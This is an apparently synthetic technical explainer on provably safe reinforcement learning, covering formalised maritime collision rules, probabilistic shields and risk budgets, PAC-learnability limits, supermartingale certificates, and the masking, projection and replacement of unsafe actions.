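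- When two ships cross, the one that sees the other on its starboard (right) side gives way by turning to starboard.
- When two ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard.
- When one ship overtakes another, the overtaking ship keeps clear on either side.

A ship that doesn't have to give way is the stand-on vessel. It must keep its course and speed so that the other ship can plan around it.

The first formal version of these rules dates from 2021, and Krasowski reprints it in her dissertation. It uses metric temporal logic, and the researchers evaluated it on recorded traffic of more than 1,200 ships off the US coast. With the time limits of the 2024 version, the crossing rule reads

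G(persistent crossing → (F[0,130] turned to starboard ∧ F[60,200] ¬ collision possible)).

A crossing is persistent if it would last 60 seconds with both ships keeping their course and speed. The agent then has 130 seconds to turn by at least 20 degrees, a turn large enough for the other crew to notice. At some point between 60 and 200 seconds, the ships must no longer be on a collision course.

### From the rules to a list of manoeuvres

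A statechart, which is a diagram of modes and the conditions for switching between them, serves as the monitor automaton. It has one mode for open water, one for the stand-on vessel, one for each of the three ways of giving way, and one for emergencies. The current mode stores what the agent needs to know about the past. For example, after the agent begins to give way in a crossing, it stays in that mode until the collision course ends, even if the ships' positions start to resemble a different encounter. An emergency overrides all other modes.

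The mode determines what the agent may do. In open water it can choose any of 49 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. As the stand-on vessel it can only keep its course and speed. When it has to give way, a search finds the lawful manoeuvres:

1. The search picks a turn in the required direction that changes the course by at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds. A rate of 0.012 radians per second, for example, gives about 28 degrees.
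2. It predicts the paths of both ships, assuming that the other ship keeps its course and speed. It also enlarges the other ship's outline by a safety margin.
3. It approves the manoeuvre if the outlines never overlap and the ships end up off the collision course.
4. Otherwise it adds another 40 seconds, either with the same turn or with a steady or rising speed, and checks again. It gives up after 200 seconds.

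Five segments with 49 choices each would give about 282 million sequences. The search covers far fewer, because the ship may not switch between accelerations or start a new turn partway through. With four ways of holding or raising the speed, each opening turn leads to only 17 full-length sequences.

The agent enters emergency mode if the other ship could reach the agent's path within the next three minutes. The check allows for any movement by the other ship, including changes of course, with a speed of up to 10 m/s and an acceleration of up to 0.045 m/s². That acceleration can shift a ship by about 730 m in three minutes. In emergency mode, a separate controller takes over and normally steers the agent behind the other ship's stern. If the other ship is coming almost straight at the agent, the controller turns the agent by 90 degrees. If the other ship is approaching from behind and a short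 acceleration is certain to resolve the danger, the controller speeds the agent up.

### Results against unshielded agents

Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 critical encounters, using 70 per cent for training and the rest for testing. They also tested the agents on 49 critical encounters from a month of recorded traffic, with the agent replacing one of the two ships. One kind of comparison agent was penalised for collisions, and another was also rewarded for following the rules. They trained ten agents of each kind. The table shows the share of trips that reached the goal, the share that ended in a collision, and the average number of rule violations per trip.

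| Agent | Constructed encounters | Recorded encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 86.8% / 3.13% / 2.65 | 83.1% / 0.41% / 0.75 |
| Reward for following rules | 90.7% / 2.85% / 2.24 | 84.7% / 0.41% / 0.82 |
| Collision penalty, check added after training | 44.0% / 0% / 0 | 78.3% / 0% / 0 |
| Reward for following rules, check added after training | 47.6% / 0% / 0 | 82.4% / 0% / 0 |
| Trained with the check | 86.3% / 0% / 0 | 78.2% / 0% / 0 |

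The reward for following the rules barely reduced collisions and violations, while the check eliminated both. In the constructed encounters, the agent trained with the check reached its goal almost as often as the agent with only a collision penalty. Agents that were given the check only after training reached their goals about half as often as before. The researchers think that the check led these agents into situations that had rarely or never occurred in training.

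Training the agent with the check made no significant difference in the recorded encounters. These situations were less critical, and the numbers are small. Ten agents each ran 49 encounters, so a collision rate of 0.41 per cent means two collisions in 490 trips.

### Mistakes in the formulas

A proof of compliance with a formula can't show that the formula matches the law. The printed ship rules contain several mistakes and weaknesses that such a proof would not reveal.

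Under the rules, two ships are on a collision course if they would meet within a set time. The formula for this in Krasowski's dissertation has the inequality reversed, so it requires their relative speed to be at most the distance between them divided by that time. Suppose the limit is 420 seconds, as in the 2024 paper, and two ships 2 km apart approach each other at a relative speed of 10 m/s. They will meet in 200 seconds, but they don't satisfy the formula, because 10 m/s is more than 2,000/420, or about 4.8 m/s. At 10 km apart they would satisfy it, although they would need 1,000 seconds to meet. The text next to the formula describes the condition correctly, and the inequality in the 2024 paper is correct.

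The 2024 paper has a similar mistake elsewhere. According to its text, an emergency ends when the other ship is behind the agent, moving away, and more than a minimum distance away (350 m in the tests). But the printed formula requires a distance of at most 350 m. An agent that followed the formula would stay in emergency mode even if the other ship were 1 km behind it and sailing away.

Both may be printing errors, and the software may use the correct versions. But a ship controller built from the printed formulas could provably obey them and still be unsafe.

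The 2021 crossing rule can wrongly treat an encounter as resolved while the ships are still on a collision course. It considers the encounter over when the predicate "crossing" becomes false, and this predicate requires the other ship to be on the starboard side. If the other ship is 30 degrees to starboard and the agent turns 40 degrees in that direction, the other ship is then about 10 degrees to port, and the predicate becomes false even if the ships are still going to collide. The 2024 version requires the collision course itself to end.

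Krasowski and Althoff made two other corrections. The earlier definition of a collision course ignored near misses, so they extended it to ships that would pass within two ship lengths. They also dropped a rule that ships must keep a safe distance at all times, which another ship could break on its own. The emergency rule that replaced it requires only that the agent respond correctly.

### What the other ship does

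The search for a lawful manoeuvre assumes that the other ship will keep its course and speed. In a crossing or an overtaking, the law requires it to. In a head-on meeting, the other ship should turn away, so the assumption is cautious. If the other ship behaves differently, the agent has to rely on the emergency controller.

Krasowski and Althoff did not verify that the emergency controller prevents collisions. The regulations require a last-minute manoeuvre but do not define how to minimise the risk, and they do not describe a state in which a ship is safe indefinitely. Traffic rules for cars do provide such states. The proof therefore covers only compliance with the rules, and the absence of collisions is a test result. In the constructed encounters, the emergency controller steered the ship for about 6 per cent of the time, or 40 seconds of an average trip of 647 seconds. The other ships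 in those encounters kept nearly constant course and speed, so the tests provide little evidence about encounters with a ship that turns unexpectedly.

The formula for emergencies also promises more than the agent can guarantee:

G(emergency → (emergency manoeuvre U emergency resolved)).

If "until" has its usual strong meaning, every emergency has to end. In the model, the other ship can travel at 10 m/s and the agent at no more than 9.5 m/s, so a ship that kept chasing the agent could keep the emergency from ever ending. The statechart ensures only the weak version of "until", in which the agent continues the emergency manoeuvre for as long as the emergency lasts.

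The proof also doesn't show that the search always finds a lawful manoeuvre. The researchers chose the time limits by hand so that the agent notices an encounter early enough to give way before it becomes an emergency. They leave it to future research to prove that these limits always work.

With three ships, the regulations can be impossible to obey. The agent may have to keep its course for one ship and turn away for another, and the regulations don't specify which duty comes first. Krasowski and Althoff conclude that no one can verify compliance in such situations until the regulations resolve the conflict.

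## What can be guaranteed when the system is random or unknown?

A hard guarantee requires a bounded disturbance set W, but many models of random systems put no bound on the disturbances. For example, a model of a drone may draw each gust of wind from a normal distribution, which allows gusts of any strength.

An engineer can cut the distribution off and prove safety against the remaining gusts. If W covers three standard deviations on either side of the average, 0.27 per cent of gusts are still stronger. Over 1,000 independent steps, the chance of meeting at least one of them is 93 per cent. With five standard deviations it falls to 0.06 per cent, but the larger W makes the agent more cautious, and some risk remains. The specification therefore has to state how much risk is acceptable:

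P(φ) ≥ 1 − p.

Here φ can be any of the three forms of specification, and p is the highest acceptable probability of violating it.

Noise rules out a hard guarantee only if it can affect the specification. A random electricity price, for example, doesn't change the level in a water tank. Unknown probabilities don't always rule out a hard guarantee either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves that a shield can keep an agent out of bad states without knowing any probabilities, as long as its model is conformant.

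A reach-avoid specification requires a list of exactly the transitions that can occur, so a conformant model isn't enough. Suppose a robot enters a corridor because the model gives the door at the far end some chance of opening on each attempt. In the model, a robot that keeps trying gets through with probability one, however small that chance is. But if the real door is locked, the robot can never reach its target. According to Carr and colleagues, hard guarantees of this kind are generally impossible with a weaker model.

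### Risk per step, per run and on average

If each step carries an independent risk of one in a thousand, as in the earlier example, only about 37 per cent of 1,000-step runs are safe. For 99 per cent of these runs to be safe, the engineer has to reduce the risk at each step to about 1 in 100,000.

Without independence, a risk of 0.1 per cent at each step is even less informative about the whole run. If runs last 1,000 steps, the violations may all occur in the same runs, so that one run in 1,000 is unsafe at every step and the rest have no violations. Or every run may contain exactly one violation, at a random step. The only bound on a run's risk that holds in every case is the sum of the step risks, which here is 100 per cent.

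Many algorithms in the wider field of safe reinforcement learning limit an expected cost instead. For example, each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and the average total per run must not exceed d. With d = 1, a policy may produce one unsafe step in every run, or 1,000 unsafe steps in one run out of 1,000. Markov's inequality implies that the share of runs with any unsafe step is at most d. A limit of 0.05 therefore keeps at least 95 per cent of runs free of unsafe steps, while a limit of 1 or more does not guarantee that any run is free of them.

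Discounting weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts as 0.0066, so a policy that always collides at that step satisfies a limit of 0.01.

An expected cost equals the probability of a violation if it counts only the first violation and has no discount. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show how an agent can achieve the highest reward while keeping that probability within a limit. In a finite model, under standard conditions, the agent can choose at random between at most two fixed policies at the start and follow the chosen one throughout.

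Suppose a careful policy never crashes and earns 10 points, while a fast one crashes in half of its runs and earns 30 on average. If the crash risk over all runs is limited to 5 per cent, the agent may use the fast policy in a tenth of its runs, which raises the average reward to 12. This meets the limit, but the risk in each fast run is still 50 per cent. A threshold on whole runs therefore limits how often violations happen, but not the risk in a particular run once that run is under way.

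### Shields that compare risks

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute the lowest achievable probability of a violation after each action, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Let v(a) be this probability for action a, and v* the smallest value among the available actions. The shield allows a if

δ · v(a) ≤ v*.

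With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest possible risk. If the safest action has a risk of 2 per cent, the limit is 4 per cent, and if the safest has a risk of 40 per cent, the limit is 80 per cent. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has an action available. The absolute threshold that Könighofer and colleagues use in their later review gives a clearer limit but may leave the agent with no action.

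The assumption about later behaviour is a weakness. Suppose the risk of collision per step is 0.1 per cent when driving slowly and 1.1 per cent when driving fast. Ten slow steps have a total risk of 1 per cent. One fast step followed by nine slow ones has a risk just under 2 per cent, so a shield with δ = 0.5 and a ten-step horizon allows the fast step. The shield repeats this calculation at every step, so it can allow ten fast steps in a row, which have a total risk of 10.5 per cent.

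Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability. They describe a stricter alternative that assumes the worst possible choices after the current action and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a fixed threshold. This limits the total risk but can block every action or leave the agent too little freedom.

Their shield looks only ten steps ahead, partly because the probability of a violation in an endless run is often one. With an endless horizon, every action would then have the same value, so the shield could not distinguish safer actions from riskier ones. Errors in the learned model also accumulate over longer horizons.

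The researchers tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They learned the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes and left the dots out of the safety model. For one maze, this reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The table shows how often the agent cleared the maze during 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Cleared without shield | Cleared with shield | Time to compute the shield |
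|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the agent from being surrounded. The shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340, because the agent survived longer and collected more dots. In a simulated warehouse, the researchers shielded a forklift only at the crossings nearest the exit. The share of successful runs rose from 16 per cent without a shield to 31 per cent with two shielded crossings and 71 per cent with eight.

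### A risk budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the risk of the whole run by giving the agent a budget. At the start the budget is p, the acceptable probability of violating the formula. Before each step, the agent chooses an action and a new budget for every state that could follow. The shield enforces two conditions:

- The new budget in each state is at least β, a precomputed upper bound on the risk that remains there if the agent acts as safely as possible. In an error state, β is 1.
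- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, is at most the current budget.

When the transition probabilities are uncertain, a robust Markov decision process gives a range for each of them. The second condition has to hold for the worst values within these ranges.

Suppose the budget is 5 per cent, and an action leads to state A or B. The probability of B is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the remaining risk β is 1 per cent in A and 10 per cent in B. In the worst case, the action's risk is

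0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%,

so the shield allows it. The agent can spend the remaining 1.3 percentage points later. If it adds them to both states, its new budget is 2.3 per cent in A and 11.3 per cent in B, and the worst-case average is exactly 5 per cent. The researchers' software divides the spare budget in this way, by adding the same amount everywhere, although the theory allows any other division.

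The average budget never rises above p, and a run that violates the formula ends with a budget of 1, so at most a fraction p of runs can violate the formula. Unlike the comparison of v(a) with v*, the budget also depends on the risks the agent has already taken. Two runs in the same state can therefore have different budgets left, so a probability threshold requires memory even for a plain unsafe set.

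For a temporal formula, the shield tracks the budget together with the state of the monitor automaton. The formula has to express a safety property. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove two main results for the ranges in the model:

- Soundness: every policy that obeys the shield satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − p, and the agent always has an allowed choice.
- Optimality: if β is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much as the best safe policy. If β is only an upper bound, the possible loss depends on its error.

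Soundness can hold even when the state space is infinite, provided that a finite abstraction describes everything relevant to safety. Optimality also requires the agent's history in the abstraction to determine its history in the full model. Otherwise, a good policy might behave differently in two states that the shield can't distinguish, and the shield might be unable to verify that policy.

### Where the ranges come from

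The researchers obtain the ranges by sampling every action in every state many times and computing a standard confidence interval (Clopper–Pearson) for each transition probability. If all the true probabilities lie in their ranges, the soundness proof applies to the real system. The guarantee therefore contains two probabilities. For example, there may be 95 per cent confidence that the agent satisfies the formula in at least 99 per cent of its runs.

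Samples alone can't prove that a transition is impossible. If 1,000 trials of an action never lead to a collision, the 99 per cent confidence interval for the collision probability still extends to 0.53 per cent. In the worst case within that interval, every step carries a 0.53 per cent chance of collision, and a run with no time limit would almost certainly include one.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore also assume that the engineer knows either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability that every possible transition exceeds. If this minimum is 5 per cent and an action has led to the same next state in all of 104 trials, the engineer can rule out an overlooked transition at 99 per cent confidence.

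All the ranges have to be correct together. A grid with 225 cells and five actions has up to 253,125 transitions. For 95 per cent confidence that every range is correct, each one can have only about a 2 in 10 million chance of being wrong. This only about triples the number of trials required for each action in each cell, from 104 to 315.

The researchers tested the method on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pac-Man game. One of their formulas was

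P(G(bomb → F[0,10](medic ∧ X medic))) ≥ 0.99.

The agent must, with at least 99 per cent probability, reach a medic within ten steps of every contact with a bomb and still be there one step later. The monitor has 22 states, so the 225 grid cells become 4,950 pairs of a cell and a monitor state. Other tasks had much lower thresholds. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, where one move in ten goes wrong, the specification allowed the ghost to catch the agent in half of the runs.

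The robust shields met the required probability in all the tests. Shields that treated the measured frequencies as exact often fell short when there were few samples, although their agents often earned high rewards. In the example with states A and B, such a shield might use 0.2 for the probability of B and calculate a risk of 2.8 per cent. If the limit were 3 per cent, it would allow the action, even though the true risk could be 3.7 per cent.

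With few samples, the robust shields lowered the reward, and in slippery Pac-Man the ranges were at first too wide to build a shield. With more samples, the rewards approached those of a shield built with the exact probabilities.

These tests are weak evidence for the thresholds, because the researchers evaluated each agent on 15 episodes with each of three random seeds, or 45 episodes in total. A policy that satisfies the formula only 95 per cent of the time would complete 45 episodes without a violation about 10 per cent of the time. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on the proof, which requires samples of every action in every state of the abstraction, including the dangerous ones. The researchers took these samples from a simulator, so the guarantee transfers to a physical machine only if the simulator's probabilities match the machine's.

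The optimality result for learned ranges can also be very weak. For undiscounted rewards, it depends on how long a run takes to reach either a violation or a region that is safe forever. The paper's general bound on this time is n/qⁿ, where n is the number of pairs of state and monitor value and q is a minimum probability. With ten pairs and q = 0.1, the bound is 100 billion steps. This affects how much reward the agent may lose, but not its safety.

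### Verifying a finished policy by sampling

An engineer can also run a policy many times and check each run against the formula. If the policy violates the formula in more than a share ε of its runs, the probability that K independent runs are all clean is less than (1 − ε)^K. After K clean runs, the engineer can therefore claim a violation probability of at most ε with confidence

1 − (1 − ε)^K.

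Showing with 99 per cent confidence that a policy's failure probability is at most ε = 0.01 takes 459 independent runs without a failure. For ε = 0.001 it takes 4,603, and for one in a million about 4.6 million. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of state variables or the length of the specification, so this method avoids the exponential growth of grids and automata. It can also treat the system as a black box. But the guarantee is probabilistic and covers only one policy and one distribution of starting states. A policy that always fails in a region containing half a per cent of the starting states can still meet a limit of 1 per cent.

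Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, use this test to improve an existing controller in three steps:

1. They add random disturbances from a small set to the controller's commands and check that it still satisfies a formula in signal temporal logic.
2. They train an agent to choose the changes to the commands from the same set, with a reward only for performance.
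3. They fix the trained policy and repeat the test.

The third step is necessary because the trained policy can push in the same direction at every step, whereas random changes largely cancel out. In the experiment, the agent could change the turning rate by up to 0.01 radians per second, and a run lasted up to 300 steps of 0.033 seconds. Without correction by the controller, a constant push over a full run would turn the robot by about 0.1 radians, roughly 30 times the typical effect of random changes. During training, the agent did mostly move towards the edge of the allowed set. The first test therefore makes safe behaviour during training likely but doesn't guarantee it.

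A small wheeled robot had to drive to a goal. If the robot and a moving obstacle would come within 0.4 m of each other in the next second, the robot had to turn in a prescribed direction. Krasowski and colleagues used 50 simulated runs for each test, which gives 92.3 per cent confidence that the policy is safe in at least 95 per cent of runs. The lowest robustness value, which would be negative if any run had broken the rule, was 0.276 for the original controller and 0.221 for the trained agent, so both passed.

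The average over 200 runs rose from 0.76 to 0.78 with training, but the standard deviations were above 0.3, so the difference is smaller than the sampling error. The agent had little room to improve because it could change the speed by at most 2 mm per second.

The researchers also ran both controllers on a real robot in the Robotarium, a laboratory that others can use remotely. The controllers ran in real time without special optimisation, because the method doesn't predict the safety of each action during the run. In the low-scoring runs, the robot had to evade the obstacle and ran out of time before reaching the goal. The stated confidence comes from simulated runs, so it applies to the real robot only if the robot's outcomes have the same distribution as the simulated ones.

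The calculation also assumes that this distribution doesn't change over time and that the engineer tests only one policy. With 50 runs, a policy that violates the formula 5 per cent of the time has a 7.7 per cent chance of passing. If the engineer retrains the agent after each failure and tests ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 55 per cent. To keep the stated confidence, the engineer needs more runs per test.

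### Can an agent learn "always safe" from samples alone?

Sampling can verify a given policy over runs of limited length, but finding the best policy for an endless run is harder. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask which formulas in linear temporal logic are PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable. For such a formula, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability in every environment with a given number of states and actions, using a number of samples fixed in advance.

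They prove that this is possible only for formulas whose truth can always be determined within a fixed number of steps. "Safe for the next 1,000 steps" and "at the charger within 1,000 steps" are learnable, but "eventually at the charger" is not. "Always safe" without a time limit is not learnable either, even though it is a safety property. A violation would show up after finitely many steps, but observing a run for any finite number of steps cannot confirm that it will stay safe.

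The proof uses two environments that an agent can't tell apart. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions. In the first, one action leads to a good state with probability q at each step, and the other leads to a bad state with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The second environment swaps the two actions. The right action never leads to the bad state, but an agent that keeps choosing the wrong one eventually reaches that state with probability one.

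If q is one in a billion, a million trials have a 99.9 per cent chance of showing no transition. The agent then has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it is certain to violate the specification eventually, when the other action would have been certain to keep it safe. For any number of samples, some q is small enough to cause this problem. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the wrong action would have only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a violation.

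This doesn't contradict the earlier safety proofs, which all start with a model of the system. It also suggests that knowing a minimum transition probability restores a guarantee. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 per cent, 459 trials of one of these actions have a 99 per cent probability of revealing where it leads.

Knowing which transitions are possible also solves this example, because the engineer can see which action leads to the bad state, but it doesn't solve every problem. Suppose both actions can lead to either state, but one favours the good state by 60 to 40 and the other favours the bad state by the same ratio. If such transitions are rare enough, the engineer again learns nothing from the samples. The engineer then can't build a robust shield with a limit below 60 per cent, because the wide ranges don't rule out a higher risk. The shield's guarantee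 remains correct, but the agent gets no policy.

Yang and colleagues also suggest changing the objective. Their later paper, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023), shows that an objective is learnable if, for every tolerance, some finite number of steps determines its value to within that tolerance. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

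A discounted reward meets the condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 688 adds at most 0.1 to the total. "Always safe" fails it because two runs can be identical for a million steps before one becomes unsafe, giving them values of 1 and 0. Yang and colleagues apply the result to reward machines, which are automata that give discounted rewards for progress on a temporal task. These objectives are learnable, but the discount again means that a late violation barely changes the total.

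### Certificates for trained policies

If the engineer knows the law of motion and the distribution of the noise, a proof can cover an endless run in a continuous space without any sampling. For a fixed policy, which may be a neural network, the engineer looks for a function V of the state with four properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- V is at most p in every starting state.
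- From every safe state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value.

V is called a supermartingale certificate because a supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. The proof is the same as for the risk budget. The average of V can't rise above p, and V reaches at least 1 in any run that becomes unsafe, so at most a fraction p of runs can become unsafe. The bound β in a robust shield plays the same role as V for a finite model with uncertain probabilities.

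A system with unbounded noise may have no such certificate for an endless run, because a violation can be certain to happen eventually. The engineer can instead let the average of V rise by up to a small amount c per step. The probability of a violation within T steps is then at most V(s₀) + cT.

Suppose a trained policy halves a car's distance x from the centre of its lane at each step, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm then shifts the car. The car starts in the centre and must stay within 1 m of it. With x in metres, the engineer can try V = x². Its average after one step is x²/4 + 0.0001, so c = 0.0001 is enough, and the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 10 per cent. With V = x⁴, a similar calculation gives c = 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ and a risk of at most 0.0036 per cent. Only V has changed, so a high bound may reflect a poor certificate rather than a dangerous policy.

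For more complicated systems, a second neural network can represent V. The engineer trains it at sampled states and then has to prove the four properties at every state. One way is to check a grid of points with a safety margin. If the difference between V and its average next value can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, and no state is more than 0.001 from a grid point, a margin of 0.01 covers the states in between. Where the check fails, the engineer trains the network further. The number of grid points again grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Like any offline proof, the certificate covers only the finished policy.

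A reach-avoid specification needs a stronger condition. At every step before the system reaches the target, V must fall by at least a fixed amount c on average whenever it is below 1. Since V is never negative, it can't keep falling forever, so with probability one the run reaches either the target or a state where V is at least 1. The probability of the second outcome is at most p. If V starts at 0.05 and falls by an average of 0.0001 per step, the run takes at most 500 steps on average and reaches the target safely with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Unbounded noise after arrival doesn't matter, because the specification ends at the target.

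For a safety formula in temporal logic, V also depends on the monitor automaton's current state and must be at least 1 in the error state. For example, V can be low for a car at the stop line that has waited three steps, and high for one that is already rolling forward after two.

A requirement such as GF(at the station), which means that a shuttle bus keeps returning to the station, needs a different certificate. This certificate is a function that is never negative. Its value must fall on average by a fixed amount whenever the bus is elsewhere, but may rise by a limited amount when the bus is at the station. If the bus stopped returning, the value would have to fall forever, which is impossible, so the bus returns infinitely often with probability one. Other temporal formulas require combinations of such functions over the states of an automaton, and the engineer has to check the conditions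 for each state.

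## How does the specification limit the correction of unsafe actions?

When a check rejects an action, the machine needs another one to carry out. Suppose the car from the braking example is 18 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and every half second its agent can choose any acceleration between −5 and 3 m/s². The one-step check verifies accelerations from −5 to about 2.5 m/s². To prevent the car from accelerating at 3 m/s², the method has to change that choice or rule it out beforehand.

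Krasowski and colleagues' survey groups provably safe methods by whether they correct unsafe actions through masking, projection or replacement. The specification, the model and the action space together determine whether the verified actions come as a list, a set described by inequalities, or a single emergency manoeuvre. Not every correction works with every form, so the specification limits the choice of correction without dictating it.

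### Masking, projection and replacement

Let A(s) be the set of verified actions in state s, which are those with φ(s, a) = 1.

Masking lets the agent choose only from A(s). If there are finitely many actions, the mask sets the probability of each unverified action to zero and scales up the others:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b φ(s, b) π(b | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a. If a policy assigns 0.5 to accelerating, 0.3 to holding speed and 0.2 to braking, and the check rejects accelerating, the masked probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

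Projection lets the agent propose anything and executes the nearest verified action:

ã = the action a′ in A(s) with the smallest distance to a.

The car would accelerate at 2.5 m/s² instead of 3.

Replacement executes the proposed action if the check has verified it. Otherwise, it executes a substitute ψ(s) from A(s), which need not resemble the proposal. The substitute is either a random verified action or the output of a fail-safe controller. For the car, the substitute would be either a random acceleration between −5 and 2.5 m/s², which averages −1.25 m/s², or full braking.

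### Which correction fits which specification?

A shield for a temporal rule in a finite model already lists the allowed actions for every state and memory value, so masking needs no further computation. The list of lawful manoeuvres for the container ship works the same way. Projection rarely suits such lists because actions often have no sensible distance between them; for example, braking is not obviously closer to a left turn than to a right turn.

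Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest verified one, and it suits safe sets with flat boundaries. Walter and colleagues prove that if the safe set is a zonotope and the model of the next step is linear with a bounded error, the verified actions form a convex set. Solving a quadratic program then gives the nearest verified action. Barrier functions and predictive filters also produce inequalities that an optimiser can use directly.

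Unsafe sets often split the verified actions into disconnected pieces. For example, a robot heading for a pillar may steer left or right but not go straight, so projection has to replace the unsafe action with a left or right turn. A tiny change in the proposed action can then switch the executed action from a left turn to a right turn.

Replacement needs only one verified action. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a fail-safe controller is the only feasible option when the situation is too complex, or time too short, to compute A(s) during the run. Masking the ship's 49 actions in open water would require checking each one, while fail-safe replacement checks only the proposed action.

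| Verified actions | Typical source | Masking | Projection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finite list | Shield for a temporal rule | Needs only the list | Often lacks a sensible distance | Pick another action from the list |
| One convex set | Safe set with flat boundaries and a linear model | Needs a continuous mask | Quadratic program | Sample from the set or use a fail-safe controller |
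| Several separate pieces | Unsafe sets with a way round on either side | Hard | Optimisation with yes-or-no choices | Sample from any piece or use a fail-safe controller |
| One known action | Backup plan on a crowded road | Leaves the agent no choice | Leaves no choice either | Fail-safe controller |

Of the 20 earlier general-purpose methods in the survey, nine use replacement, eight use projection and three use masking. All eight projection methods have continuous actions, all three masking methods have discrete actions, and replacement is used with both. Two of the three methods based on linear temporal logic replace discrete actions. The third turns its formula into barrier functions and projects continuous actions. A temporal rule can therefore be used with more than one kind of correction, and the choice depends on how the engineer turns the formula into a check.

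### Masks for continuous actions

With finitely many actions, a mask only has to delete entries from a list. A policy for continuous actions usually outputs a point in a fixed range, and the mask has to map this range into a set that changes with the state.

Krasowski and colleagues proposed a first version in their survey, which stretches or shrinks the action range to fit the verified set. Both must be boxes with the same centre. The car's acceleration range of −5 to 3 m/s² is centred at −1 m/s², so the largest permitted interval is −4.5 to 2.5 m/s², which excludes full braking. At the edge of the invariant set, where only full braking is safe, no suitable interval exists.

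Boxes also fit badly when the actions interact. Suppose a drone has two rotors with thrusts between 0 and 1, and it stays upright only if they differ by at most 0.1. The safe pairs form a diagonal strip that covers 19 per cent of the square of possible pairs. The largest box inside the strip covers 1 per cent of the square, so the mask would discard almost all the safe actions.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended masking to any convex set whose centre and boundary a computer can find. They tested three masks:

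- The ray mask pulls each action towards the centre c of the verified set. It executes c + (λ₁/λ₂)(a − c), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the verified set and to the edge of the full range.
- The generator mask requires a zonotope. The agent chooses how far to go along each of the line segments that make up the zonotope. In the drone example, it could choose one number for the total thrust and one for the difference.
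- The distributional mask cuts off the policy's probability distribution outside the verified set and samples from the rest with a random walk.

In the car example, the ray mask changes a proposed acceleration of 3 m/s² to 2.5 m/s², but it also changes a safe proposal of 0 m/s² to about −0.15 m/s². Projection and replacement don't change safe proposals.

The researchers trained agents with PPO on four simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In the first, a point had to reach a goal behind a round obstacle. In the next two, a quadrotor had to hover, first in two dimensions and then in three. In the fourth, a walking robot had to keep its total power below a limit. The researchers chose this constraint to show that masks also work for constraints other than safety. The table gives the average reward after training.

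| Task | Share of actions allowed | No correction | Sampled replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal behind an obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 |
| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Walking robot | about 8% | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

The masks did clearly better than replacement in the first and last tasks and about as well on the quadrotors. Stolz and colleagues conclude from the first three tasks that masking seems to do better than replacement when the allowed share is not too small. The walking robot doesn't fit this pattern because it had the smallest allowed share but one of the largest gains. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 993 for the ray mask.

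For the 2D quadrotor, the researchers also tried to restrict the verified set to a box. The optimisation that computes the set then often had no solution, so the earlier mask was unsuitable for this task.

The distributional mask got similar rewards in the first three tasks. On the walking robot, which has six action variables, it ran about 170 times slower than uncorrected PPO, so the researchers left it out. The generator mask took 1.6 times as long as uncorrected PPO, and the ray mask took 2.7 times as long.

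All three masks require the allowed actions to form a single convex set, so none of them can include both ways around a pillar. An engineer would have to choose one side in advance, or let the agent choose a side first and then a steering angle. Stolz and colleagues leave sets made of separate pieces to future work.

### The 2023 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three corrections on two balancing tasks. In one, the agent had to keep a pendulum upright. In the other, it had to hold a quadrotor that moved only in a vertical plane at a fixed point, despite a bounded disturbance. They used five algorithm variants: TD3, SAC and PPO with continuous actions, and DQN and PPO with discrete ones. They trained each configuration with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

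In each task, all corrections used the same control invariant set and the same one-step check. Replacement used random verified actions, and an extra variant of it used a fail-safe controller.

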